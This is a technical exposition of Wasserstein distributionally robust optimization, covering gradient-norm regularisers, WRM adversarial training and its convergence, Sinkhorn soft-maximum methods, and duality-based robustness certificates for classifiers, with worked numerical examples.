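Suppose $\|w\|_2=2$ and all the data lie at one point with margin 3, where the loss is about 0.049. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the order-1 adversary's worst-case loss is higher by exactly $0.1\times2=0.2$. The adversary approaches this increase in an odd way, by moving a tiny share of the mass very far. Moving 1% of it a distance of 10 raises the loss by 0.170, and moving 0.1% a distance of 100 raises it by 0.197. A pointwise adversary with the same radius can raise the loss by only 0.010. The penalty $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ therefore gives a valid certificate for a linear classifier against small perturbations, but in this example it is about twenty times larger than the increase they can cause.

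Pixel values are bounded, which rules out such moves. The penalised loss is still an upper bound on the worst case, because the first inequality above holds everywhere, but the two may no longer be equal. According to Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, the exact problem for logistic regression becomes intractable on a bounded set of inputs, though a decomposition algorithm can still handle it. Sinha and colleagues say they work with the penalised problem directly partly because only a narrow range of losses and costs have exact regularisers.

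### Small budgets and the gradient norm

For a smooth loss and a small budget, a Taylor expansion gives an approximate regulariser. Go back to the squared Euclidean cost, with $\rho=\varepsilon^2$ and fixed labels, and let $g(x_0)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at $x_0$. If $L$ is the smoothness constant, meaning that the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved, then for any move $u$

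$$\ell(x_0+u)=\ell(x_0)+g(x_0)\cdot u+r(u),\qquad |r(u)|\le\tfrac{L}{2}\|u\|_2^2 .$$

Ignore $r$ for the moment. The loss is then linear around each data point, and the surrogate exceeds it by $\|g(x_0)\|_2^2/(4\gamma)$, just as it did by $a^2/(4\gamma)$ for a linear loss with slope $a$. Write $G=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\|g\|_2^2}$ for the root-mean-square gradient norm. The dual problem is the one already solved for the linear loss, with $G$ in place of $|a|$, so the best penalty is $G/(2\varepsilon)$ and

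$$\sup_{P:\,W_2(P,P_0)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\approx\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell]+\varepsilon\,G .$$

In the worst case, the remainder $r$ adds $\frac L2\|u\|_2^2$ to the adversary's gain. This has the same effect as lowering the penalty from $\gamma$ to $\gamma-L/2$, and it raises the minimum of the dual by $L\varepsilon^2/2$. For the lower bound, an adversary that moves each input by $\varepsilon g(x_0)/G$ has a mean squared displacement of exactly $\varepsilon^2$ and gains at least $\varepsilon G-L\varepsilon^2/2$. If inputs are free to move in every direction, the approximation is therefore at most $L\varepsilon^2/2$ above or below the true value.

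Gao and colleagues allow each data point its own bound on how fast the gradient changes around it. At order 2, their remainder is $\varepsilon^2$ times the largest of these bounds, so a single data point in a sharply curved region can spoil the guarantee for the whole data set. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Sauldubois, 2026) computes the $\varepsilon^2$ term exactly. This term is half the curvature of the loss in the direction of the first-order attack, averaged with more weight on the points that move farther. The theorem requires a distribution with no mass on single points, so it doesn't cover a finite training set. Its conditions also effectively require the loss to be strongly concave in the input, whereas the logistic loss of a linear classifier is convex.

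The first-order term exists for other orders too. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, prove that for any finite order $p>1$ the worst-case loss initially rises at the rate

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\|g\|_*^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q},\qquad q=\frac{p}{p-1},$$

per unit of radius. At order 2 this is the root-mean-square gradient norm. As the order goes to infinity, which gives the pointwise adversary, $q$ goes to 1 and the rate becomes the plain average. If half of the data points have gradient norm 0 and half have gradient norm 2, the pointwise adversary gains $1\times\varepsilon$ and the order-2 distributional adversary about $1.41\times\varepsilon$. The more uneven the gradients, the more the second adversary gains from choosing whom to perturb.

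Order 1 is excluded because the gradient norm at the data may not determine how fast the worst-case loss initially rises. In the logistic example, the gradient norm at the data point is 0.095, but the order-1 worst-case loss rises at a rate of 2 from the start because the adversary uses the steep part of the loss far from the data.

Bartl and colleagues propose the rate as a measure of a network's robustness that depends on neither the architecture nor the attack algorithm. They also show that robust training has no first-order advantage over ordinary training in worst-case loss, provided that ordinary training picks the flattest of its equally good solutions. Intuitively, robust training shifts the best parameters by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. Near the minimum of the ordinary loss, such a shift changes both that loss and the term $\varepsilon G$ by only about $\varepsilon^2$.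 The condition on ordinary training matters a great deal for large networks, because many parameter settings can fit the training data about equally well but have very different gradients.

### Why the expansion is not a certificate

A certificate has to hold at the stated budget, but the expansion guarantees only that the error becomes negligible relative to $\varepsilon$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. This does not bound the error at, say, $\varepsilon=0.5$. The expansion can also underestimate the worst case. For a loss that is convex in the input, it never exceeds the true worst case, because a convex function lies on or above its tangents and the first-order attack therefore increases the loss by at least $\varepsilon G$.

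The logistic example is simple enough to solve exactly at order 2. Its smoothness constant is $L=\|w\|_2^2/4=1$.

| Radius $\varepsilon$ | First-order estimate | Exact worst-case loss | Estimate plus $L\varepsilon^2/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 0.096 | 0.142 | 0.221 |
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.392 | 0.643 |

The estimate is good at a radius of 0.1, but at 0.5 it misses almost half of the increase in loss. The best attack at 0.5 moves about 97% of the mass by 0.21 and the remaining 3% by 2.79, across the decision boundary to where the loss is steep. The gradient at the original data point gives no information about that region. The last column is always an upper bound, so it could serve as a certificate, but it needs a valid $L$ and is already loose in this example.

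With a neural network the gap can be much larger. If the loss is flat at the data points and rises steeply a short distance away, $G$ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the ordinary loss. Penalising $G$ during training may even encourage this shape, since the penalty only acts at the data points. Bai and colleagues use the same expansion for image classifiers and build distributional attacks on it. They acknowledge that they can't compute the exact worst-case loss of a sufficiently expressive network. They call their resulting bounds on accuracy "certified", but the bounds are accurate only to first order in the radius, so they are useful estimates that are fast to compute, not certificates in the sense of Sinha and colleagues.

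### Linear regression between two known methods

With squared error the remainder has a closed form, and the comparison between the two adversaries becomes exact. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, study a linear model with residuals $r_i=w\cdot x_i-y_i$ on $n$ data points, where the adversary may move inputs but not outputs. They prove that for every order $p$ from 2 to infinity the worst-case loss is

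$$\max_{t_1,\dots,t_n\ge0}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+t_i\|w\|_*\big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon .$$

This is adversarial training with a separate radius $t_i$ for each data point and a limit on a kind of average of the radii. (Below order 2 the worst case is infinite for any nonzero weights, because the squared error outgrows the transport cost.) At infinite order every $t_i$ equals $\varepsilon$, which is the pointwise adversary. At order 2 the best choice makes $t_i$ proportional to the residual $|r_i|$. Multiplying out the squares gives

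$$\begin{aligned}
\text{order }\infty:&\quad \overline{r^2}+2\varepsilon\|w\|_*\,\overline{|r|}+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2,\\
\text{order }2:&\quad \overline{r^2}+2\varepsilon\|w\|_*\sqrt{\overline{r^2}}+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2,
\end{aligned}$$

where a bar means an average over the data. The order-2 expression is the square of $\sqrt{\overline{r^2}}+\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. When the transport cost uses the maximum norm, minimising it is the square-root Lasso, an equivalence that Stefansson and colleagues credit to Blanchet, Kang and Murthy. The two objectives differ only in the middle term, which is the gradient-norm penalty from the Taylor expansion. For residuals of 0 and 2, with $\|w\|_*=\varepsilon=1$, the pointwise adversary causes an average loss of 5. The order-2 adversary causes 5.83 by leaving the well-fitted point alone and spending everything on the other.

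The fitted models also part ways at the extremes of the radius. Suppose there are more weights than data points, so that many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. Below a certain radius, the robust solution is simply the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm. The threshold is the same for all orders above 2 and typically higher at order 2. At the other end, a large enough radius makes $w=0$ optimal. Take inputs $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ with outputs 3 and 1, and the Euclidean norm. The formulas in the paper give these thresholds:

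| Order | Perfect fit up to | Zero weights from |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| $\infty$ | 0.53 | 0.79 |

At order 2, the solution jumps from a perfect fit to predicting nothing, while under the pointwise adversary the transition is gradual. This example is extreme, but it shows that the same radius can regularise by very different amounts under the two adversaries. Computing both thresholds before tuning is useful because any radius outside them gives either the same perfect fit or a useless model.

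Stefansson and colleagues offer a rule for choosing a radius between those extremes that works at every order from 2 to infinity. If the data come from a linear model with Gaussian noise and bounded inputs, a radius proportional to $\sqrt{\log(d)/n}$, where $d$ is the number of weights, makes the average squared error of the fitted values fall at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. The rate improves to $1/n$ if the true weights are sparse, the inputs are not too strongly correlated and the transport cost uses the maximum norm. In simulations at orders 2, 3, 6 and infinity, the errors fell at the predicted rates. The rule doesn't require an estimate of the noise level, because the smallest radius that works is a ratio in which the noise level cancels.

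The rule is meant for prediction, though, and its radius shrinks as the data set grows. An attacker who can change each input by a given amount does not become weaker when the defender collects more data. A radius that is right for avoiding overfitting may therefore be far too small to certify a classifier against that attacker, even though the same formula describes both problems.

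## How does penalised stochastic gradient training work, and when does it converge?

A Taylor expansion can miss attacks far from the data, so training a neural network against the distributional adversary requires carrying out the inner maximisation itself. Sinha and colleagues do this at a fixed penalty $\gamma$, with a procedure they call WRM. WRM runs gradient ascent on the input before each gradient descent step on the weights.

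### One training step

With the squared Euclidean cost and fixed labels, a single step of WRM goes as follows.

1. Draw an example $(x_0,y_0)$ from the training data.
2. Start at $x=x_0$ and repeat the update $x\leftarrow x+s\,[\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x,y_0)-2\gamma(x-x_0)]$, where $s$ is a step size. Call the final point $\hat x$.
3. Update the weights at the perturbed point: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;\hat x,y_0)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

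The bracket in step 2 is the gradient of the difference between the loss and the transport penalty. The loss gradient moves the input towards higher loss, and the term $-2\gamma(x-x_0)$ pulls it back towards $x_0$. This second term is zero at $x_0$, so the search starts in the direction of the loss gradient. It settles where the two terms cancel, at a distance from $x_0$ equal to the norm of the loss gradient at that point divided by $2\gamma$. Unlike standard adversarial training, the procedure does not project the input onto a ball. Sinha and colleagues run 15 ascent steps per example in their experiments.

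### Why the weights can ignore the search

Step 3 treats $\hat x$ as a constant, even though a different $\theta$ would have led the search somewhere else. This looks like a mistake, but at an exact maximiser it gives the exact gradient of the robust surrogate. Write $z^*$ for the maximiser and apply the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\theta\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;z^*)+\Big(\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\big[\nabla_z\ell(\theta;z^*)-\gamma\nabla_z c(z^*,z_0)\big].$$

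The bracket is the slope of the inner objective at its own peak, which is zero. The transport cost doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it contributes nothing else. (This is a case of Danskin's theorem, also known as the envelope theorem.)

Take the loss $\theta z^2$, a data point at $z_0=1$ and the cost $(z-1)^2$. For $\theta>0$ and $\gamma>\theta$, the maximiser and the surrogate are

$$z^*=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma-\theta},\qquad \phi_\gamma=\frac{\theta\gamma}{\gamma-\theta}.$$

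The surrogate's derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $\gamma^2/(\gamma-\theta)^2$. This equals $(z^*)^2$, the derivative of the loss at the maximiser. At $\theta=1$ and $\gamma=2$, both are 4, whereas the derivative of the loss at the original data point is 1.

The argument holds only if the inner objective has a single maximiser that moves smoothly with $\theta$. If two points tie for the maximum, the surrogate can have a kink at that $\theta$, and the computed gradient depends on which point the search finds. Sinha and colleagues rule this out with a condition on the curvature of the inner objective.

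### The condition on the penalty

A function is strongly concave with modulus $\lambda>0$ if it curves downwards at a rate of at least $\lambda$ in every direction. Such a function has only one peak, and gradient ascent approaches it at a geometric rate. A neural network's loss is usually not concave in the input, but the transport charge can make the difference concave. If the smoothness constant is $L$, the loss curves upwards at a rate of at most $L$, and the charge subtracts a fixed amount of curvature:

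| Transport cost | Highest possible curvature of the inner objective | Strongly concave if |
|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12\lVert z-z_0\rVert_2^2$ | $L-\gamma$ | $\gamma>L$ |
| $\lVert z-z_0\rVert_2^2$ | $L-2\gamma$ | $\gamma>L/2$ |

Sinha and colleagues state the condition as $\gamma\ge L$ (with equality giving concavity but not strong concavity) because they assume only that the cost curves upwards at a rate of at least 1, as half the squared distance does. Their experiments use the full squared distance, which curves upwards twice as fast, so the threshold there is $L/2$.

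The loss $z^2$ has $L=2$, so with the cost $(z-1)^2$ the threshold is exactly 1. The surrogate at $z_0=1$ is $\gamma/(\gamma-1)$ above it:

| Penalty $\gamma$ | Maximiser $z^*$ | Transport cost | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.0625 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 100 | 11 |
| 1 or less | none | – | infinite |

At $\gamma=1$ the two squares cancel and leave $2z-1$, which rises without limit.

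The search also slows down near the threshold. A step size of $1/(2\gamma+L)$ is safe for any loss with smoothness constant $L$. In the example, each step of this size multiplies the remaining distance to the peak by $1/3$ at $\gamma=5$ and by about $0.95$ at $\gamma=1.1$. Fifteen steps cut the distance by a factor of more than ten million at $\gamma=5$. At $\gamma=1.1$, almost half the distance remains, so the search stops near 6.2 instead of 11 and gives a surrogate of about 8.7 instead of 11.

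The strong-concavity condition allows only small budgets for the logistic classifier from the previous section, which fits Sinha and colleagues' own claim of "small to moderate" robustness. With weight norm 2 and all the data at margin 3, the classifier has $L=1$, so the penalty must exceed $1/2$. A penalty of $1/2$ moves each input by about 0.12, and a larger penalty moves it less, while the decision boundary is 1.5 away. At a radius of 0.5, the optimal penalty is $1/3$, which is below the threshold, and the best attack splits the mass between a short move and a long one. The inner objective then has two equally high peaks, and gradient ascent from the data point finds only the nearer one.

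The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because $L$ limits how fast the gradient changes everywhere and in both directions, while concavity depends only on upward curvature in the region that matters. Sinha and colleagues suggest checking the second derivatives at each training example, and on MNIST they report strong concavity for 98% of the examples at their main setting. They call this kind of check approximate, since it doesn't cover the space between the examples.

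The convergence guarantee also depends on the choice of norm. The squared maximum norm does not curve upwards in every direction. Once one pixel has changed by 0.1, for example, changing all the others by up to 0.1 does not increase it. Subtracting it can therefore leave the inner objective convex in some directions, however large the penalty. For this norm, Sinha and colleagues offer a heuristic that alternates a gradient step on the loss with a step that clips every pixel's change at a common cap, recomputed each time. Their convergence theorem does not cover this heuristic.

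### The convergence theorem

Let $F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]$ be the penalised objective. Suppose the inner objective is strongly concave with modulus $\lambda$, which is $2\gamma-L$ for the squared distance, and that every inner search ends within $\eta$ of the maximum value. With a suitable constant learning rate, and leaving out numerical constants, Sinha and colleagues' theorem for losses that are not convex in the weights is

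$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla F(\theta^t)\rVert_2^2\ \lesssim\ \sigma\sqrt{\frac{K\Delta}{T}}+\frac{M^2}{\lambda}\,\eta,\qquad K=A+\frac{M^2}{\lambda}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of weight updates, $\Delta$ is the starting objective minus its lowest possible value, and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradient from a single example. $A$ bounds how fast the weight gradient changes with the weights, $M$ bounds how fast it changes with the input, and $K$ is the resulting smoothness constant of the surrogate with respect to the weights.

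The first term falls as $1/\sqrt T$, so quadrupling the number of steps halves it. Reaching a gradient norm of $\delta$ takes on the order of $\delta^{-4}$ steps, the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a smooth non-convex loss. A small gradient means training has nearly reached a stationary point, which need not be a minimum. If the loss is also convex in the weights, other known methods solve the combined problem at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$.

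The second term does not depend on $T$, so longer training can't remove it. It comes from evaluating the weight gradient slightly away from the true maximiser. If the inner search stops with its objective $\eta$ below the maximum, it can be up to $\sqrt{2\eta/\lambda}$ away from the maximiser. In the $z^2$ example, a shortfall of 0.01 corresponds to a distance of 0.05 at $\gamma=5$ and 0.32 at $\gamma=1.1$. When $\lambda$ is large, this error takes little computation to reduce, because the number of ascent steps needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\eta$. Both terms grow without bound as $\gamma$ approaches the threshold.

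The theorem assumes that the same constants hold for all weights, which is a gap for neural networks because scaling up the weights usually makes the loss more curved. Even for the logistic classifier, $L$ is $\lVert w\rVert_2^2/4$, so doubling the weights quadruples it. A penalty that is safe at the start of training may therefore be too small by the end. The guarantee is best understood as holding while the weights stay in a region where the constants are valid, and WRM does not keep them there unless the user restricts the weights.

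In a simple implementation, Sinha and colleagues found that training with this method took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training methods. The extra time goes into the inner search, since every ascent step needs its own gradient computation through the network.

### ReLU networks and smooth activations

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a ReLU network generally has no finite $L$, and no penalty is guaranteed to make the inner problem concave. For example, take a single unit with loss $\max(0,z)$, data point $z_0=-0.1$, cost $(z-z_0)^2$ and penalty $\gamma=2$. The inner maximum is at $z=0.15$, where the surrogate is $0.15-0.125=0.025$. But the gradient at $-0.1$ is zero, so gradient ascent never leaves the data point and returns 0. Raising the penalty fixes this for $z_0=-0.1$, but at any $\gamma$, points less than $1/(4\gamma)$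 to the left of the kink have the same problem.

Better search algorithms can help in cases like this one, but not in general. The NP-hardness result from the first section rests on a construction by Katz and co-workers. It encodes 3-SAT, a standard hard problem of deciding whether a list of logical clauses can all be true at once, in the weights of a ReLU network and the limits on its input. A fast algorithm for finding the worst perturbation would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. The result is about the hardest networks and doesn't show much about a typical trained one. It also concerns perturbations with a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate, whereas WRM's search uses a penalty instead.

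Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activations such as sigmoids or exponential linear units (ELUs). An ELU equals $z$ for positive inputs and $e^z-1$ for negative ones. Its slope rises continuously to 1 as the input approaches zero from below, so it has no kink at zero. In the example above, replacing the ReLU with an ELU gives a slope of about 0.90 at $-0.1$, and gradient ascent climbs to the peak at 0.15.

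Smoothness doesn't make large attacks easy to find. A smooth activation can approximate a ReLU arbitrarily closely by bending very sharply near zero, but this makes $L$ huge. The search is then easy only at penalties so large that the adversary can barely change the input. The same code still runs at smaller penalties, but Sinha and colleagues describe it there as a heuristic.

### Replacing the maximum with a soft maximum

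Another line of work changes the adversary so that training no longer requires an exact maximiser. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, start from the cases in which the Wasserstein problem was known to be tractable. Apart from strong concavity, these were losses that are piecewise concave in the data, generalised linear models, and finite grids of possible inputs, whose size grows very quickly with the dimension. None of these three cases covers a typical image classifier.

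Their adversary has a budget in the Sinkhorn distance, which is the lowest value over couplings of the average transport cost plus $\tau$ times a relative entropy. The entropy term charges the adversary for concentrating a data point's mass on a few destinations, and a larger $\tau$ makes concentration more expensive. Duality works as before, except that a soft maximum replaces the robust surrogate. For the squared Euclidean cost on unbounded inputs it is

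$$\phi_{\gamma,\tau}(\theta;z_0)=\gamma\tau\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim N(z_0,\,\frac{\tau}{2}I)}\Big[e^{\ell(\theta;z)/(\gamma\tau)}\Big],$$

up to a constant that doesn't depend on the classifier and that can be absorbed into the budget. (With labels fixed, only the input part of $z$ varies.) In words: add Gaussian noise to the data point many times, average the exponentials of the losses, and take the logarithm. The exponential gives most of the weight to the noisy copies with the highest losses.

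As $\tau$ goes to zero, the soft maximum becomes the robust surrogate of WRM. If $\tau$ stays fixed and $\gamma$ grows, it becomes the plain average loss over the noise, which is ordinary training on noisy data. For the loss $z^2$ at $z_0=1$, the Gaussian integral has a closed form:

$$\phi_{\gamma,\tau}=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1}+\frac{\gamma\tau}{2}\log\frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1}\qquad(\gamma>1).$$

At $\gamma=2$ and $\tau=0.1$, the smoothed value is 2.07, close to the hard maximum of 2. At $\gamma=1$ and below, it is still infinite, so smoothing doesn't help when the loss grows faster than the transport cost.

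The worst-case distribution changes as well. Around each data point it has a density proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\lVert z-z_0\rVert_2^2}{\gamma\tau}\Big),$$

so the mass spreads out, with peaks at the points where WRM's adversary would put all of it. Wang and colleagues regard this as more realistic than a handful of isolated points, because real data often have a continuous distribution. That is a good argument when the concern is natural drift in the data. It is weaker for a deliberate attacker, who has no reason to spread out.

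A soft maximum can also miss a narrow peak. Suppose the loss is 1 between 0.5 and 0.51 and 0 elsewhere, the data point is at 0, and $\gamma=1$. The hard surrogate is $1-0.25=0.75$. With $\tau=0.1$, the noise lands on the peak about 0.14% of the time, and the soft surrogate is only about 0.35. As the peak narrows further, the soft surrogate approaches zero while the hard one stays at 0.75. An upper bound built from soft surrogates therefore does not, in general, certify robustness against the distributional adversary with a Wasserstein budget.

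### Sampling cost and bias

The gradient of the soft surrogate is a weighted average of $\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;z)$ over the noisy copies, with weights proportional to $e^{\ell(\theta;z)/(\gamma\tau)}$. No search is necessary, but the exact average usually can't be computed, and an estimate from finitely many copies is biased because the logarithm is concave, which makes the logarithm of a sample average too low on average. In the narrow-peak example, a batch of 100 noisy copies misses the peak about 87% of the time and then gives an estimate of exactly zero.

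Wang and colleagues show that the bias in the objective shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of copies. They analyse two estimators for a fixed penalty. The simple one draws a batch of the same size at every step, large enough to keep the bias below the target accuracy $\delta$. It needs on the order of $\delta^{-3}$ samples in total to get within $\delta$ of the best objective value.

The better estimator, randomised multilevel Monte Carlo, chooses the batch size at random. It picks a level $k$ with probability proportional to $2^{-k}$ and draws $2^k$ copies. It computes the gradient from the whole batch, subtracts the average of the gradients from its two halves, and divides the result by the probability of picking that level. (At level 0 there is only one copy, so nothing is subtracted.) On average, these differences add up to the gradient that the largest batch would give. With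 levels 0 to 10, the estimator has the same bias as a batch of 1,024 copies but draws only about 5.5 copies on average. The total falls to roughly $\delta^{-2}$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, which matches ordinary training with a convex loss.

Wang and colleagues also add an outer bisection search, which WRM lacks, to find the penalty that matches a given budget. They don't update the penalty together with the weights because the gradient estimates become unstable when the penalty is small.

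These rates assume a loss that is bounded and convex in the weights, so they don't cover the training of a deep network. The image experiments fit this restriction because they use linear classifiers on features from a ResNet-18, a standard image network that had already been trained. The rates also obscure a drawback of small $\tau$. At $\gamma\tau=0.1$, a copy with loss 1 gets about 22,000 times the weight of a copy with loss 0, and at $\gamma\tau=0.05$ about 485 million times, so a few high-loss samples can determine the estimate. Replacing the hard maximum with this weighted average avoids a search that may get stuck, but the average may need a great many samples.

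### Newer entropic and sampling methods

Wang and colleagues put the entropy term in the constraint, which defines the adversary's budget. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) recounts that Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick have studied versions with the regularisation in the objective, and with a more general regulariser in both places. Their duality theorem allows regularisers other than entropy but, according to Wang and colleagues, requires a continuous loss and a compact space. Regularisation introduces a bias wherever it is placed. The regularised distance from a distribution to itself is generally not zero, and in the doubly regularised case the robust loss bounds only a proxy for the true expected loss.

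*Entropic smoothing and gradient approximation for Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization* (2025) studies how much smoothing changes the answer. It gives approximation guarantees for a fixed amount of smoothing when the parameters stay in a compact set, and along the algorithm's path when the smoothing varies during training. The second kind is more useful for training, where one might start with a large $\tau$ to make sampling easy and then reduce it.

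Convergence results also extend to nonconvex losses. *Nested Stochastic Algorithm for Generalized Sinkhorn distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) proves that a nested algorithm reaches a gradient norm of $\delta$ with on the order of $\delta^{-4}$ gradient evaluations for the weight updates, the same dependence on $\delta$ as in the WRM theorem. Cescon, Martin and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control*, prove that the set of distributions within a Sinkhorn budget is convex and weakly compact under standard assumptions. Weak compactness helps guarantee that a worst-case distribution exists, whereas one may not exist in a Wasserstein ball. They apply their results to the control of physical systems and report none for classifiers.

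The method closest to WRM comes from Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Instead of reweighting Gaussian noise, it draws samples from the spread-out worst-case distribution itself by Langevin dynamics, which is gradient ascent with noise added at every step. For the squared Euclidean cost the update is

$$z\leftarrow z+s\Big[\tfrac1\gamma\nabla_z\ell(\theta;z)-2(z-z_0)\Big]+\sqrt{2s\tau}\,\zeta,$$

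where $\zeta$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise. The weights then take a gradient step at the sampled point, exactly as in step 3 of WRM. Setting $\tau=0$ removes the noise and gives back WRM's inner search, with the step size divided by $\gamma$.

Wang analyses two versions. The simpler one runs a long chain of noisy steps before every weight update and needs on the order of $\delta^{-6}$ gradient evaluations to reach a gradient norm of $\delta$. The other keeps its sample points between updates and moves only a few of them by one noisy step each time, which lowers this to $\delta^{-4}$. The proof for this faster version assumes infinitely many sample points per data point, though Wang reports that it also converged with finitely many in experiments on particular problems. New convergence rates in this area deserve some caution, since Wang points to an error in a concurrent analysis by Xu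 and Zhu, where a constant step size leaves a term that does not vanish.

Neither version requires strong concavity. Wang instead assumes a log-Sobolev inequality, a condition on the worst-case distribution under which the influence of the starting point on Langevin dynamics decays exponentially. Distributions with several peaks can satisfy it, so the theory covers penalties below WRM's threshold. But the decay may be extremely slow. If a region of low loss separates two peaks, the time the chain typically needs to cross it grows exponentially as $\tau$ shrinks. For the logistic classifier at $\gamma=1/3$, where a short move and a long one are equally good, a chain with little noise would stay near the short move for a very long time. A larger $\tau$ speeds up the crossing, but the adversary used in training is then further from the original one.

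## What does the certificate guarantee for a given classifier and data set?

The inner maximisation that WRM uses in training also yields a certificate for a finished classifier. With the weights $\theta$ fixed and a data set $z_1,\dots,z_n$, choose a penalty $\gamma$, solve the inner problem at every data point, average the surrogates and add $\gamma\rho$:

$$C_\gamma(\rho)=\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i).$$

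Sinha and colleagues show that this number bounds the worst-case loss at every budget $\rho$ and is exact at the achieved robustness $\hat\rho$. The calculation works for a classifier trained by any method, and $\gamma$ need not be the penalty used in training. If the data are a test set, the guarantee covers distributions near that test set. A guarantee for the population from which the test set was drawn must also account for sampling error.

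### Proof of both claims

The first claim is the upper-bound half of the duality theorem, applied to the data set. Its proof averages the following inequality, which holds for a move from any $z_i$ to any $z$, over all the mass in an attack:

$$\ell(\theta;z)\le\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+\gamma\,c(z,z_i).$$

For the second claim, move every data point to its maximiser $z_i^*$. The inequality is then an equality at every point, and the average transport cost is $\hat\rho$ by definition, so

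$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta;z_i^*)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+\gamma\hat\rho=C_\gamma(\hat\rho).$$

This attack is within the budget $\hat\rho$, so the worst-case loss is at least $C_\gamma(\hat\rho)$, and it is also at most $C_\gamma(\hat\rho)$ by the first claim. The certificate at $\hat\rho$ is therefore the average loss at the perturbed points.

Like the first claim, the second needs neither convexity nor smoothness. It is a case of a theorem in Everett's *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963). If a plan maximises payoff minus a nonnegative multiplier times the resource used, no other plan that uses no more resource has a higher payoff. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, point out that the theorem holds for arbitrary functions on an arbitrary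 set, but that for many practical problems no multiplier gives a plan that uses the prescribed amount of resource. Their remedy is a linear program that randomises over several plans. The distributional adversary can do the same by splitting a data point's mass.

When a data point has several maximisers, $\hat\rho$ depends on which one the search returns. The certificate is exact for each of them and for every mixture of them. For the two cats at $\gamma=1/49$, it is exact at every budget from 0.5 to 25.

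### One data point

In the earlier example, the loss is $z^2$, the single data point is $z_0=1$ and the cost is $(z-1)^2$. At $\gamma=5$, the achieved robustness is 0.0625 and the surrogate is 1.25, so the certificate is $1.25+5\rho$.

If $D$ is the displacement, the expected loss is $1+2\,\mathbb{E}[D]+\mathbb{E}[D^2]$. The average displacement cannot exceed $\sqrt\rho$, so the true worst-case expected loss is $(1+\sqrt\rho)^2$, which the adversary attains by moving all the mass by $\sqrt\rho$.

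| Budget $\rho$ | True worst-case loss | Certificate at $\gamma=5$ | Certificate at $\gamma=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.21 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| 0.0625 | 1.5625 | 1.5625 | 1.6875 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 6.25 | 4.5 |

Each certificate is a straight line that lies above the concave worst-case curve from the duality proof and touches the curve at its own $\hat\rho$. At $\gamma=5$ the gap between the line and the curve is $4(\sqrt\rho-0.25)^2$, so the certificate gets looser as $\rho$ moves away from $\hat\rho$ in either direction. For a particular budget, a user can compute the certificate at several penalties and keep the lowest.

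The example is a case of linear regression with weight 1 and target 0. For squared error and a weight vector $\theta$, *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) gives the surrogate in closed form as $\gamma\,\ell/(\gamma-\|\theta\|_2^2)$, where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss at the data point. When $\gamma<\|\theta\|_2^2$, the surrogate is infinite, so the certificate is still valid but gives no finite bound.

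### One bound for both adversaries

Staib and Jegelka's ordering of the two adversaries extends the certificate to perturbations of individual inputs. For the squared Euclidean cost,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|x-x_i\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x,y_i)\ \le\ \sup_{P:\,W_c(P,\hat P)\le\varepsilon^2}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\ \le\ C_\gamma(\varepsilon^2),$$

where $\hat P$ gives equal weight to every data point. The same certificate covers the adversaries between these two, because the worst-case loss at a fixed radius never rises with the order of the Wasserstein distance, as Chu notes. A certificate at order 2 thus holds at every higher order, but not at order 1.

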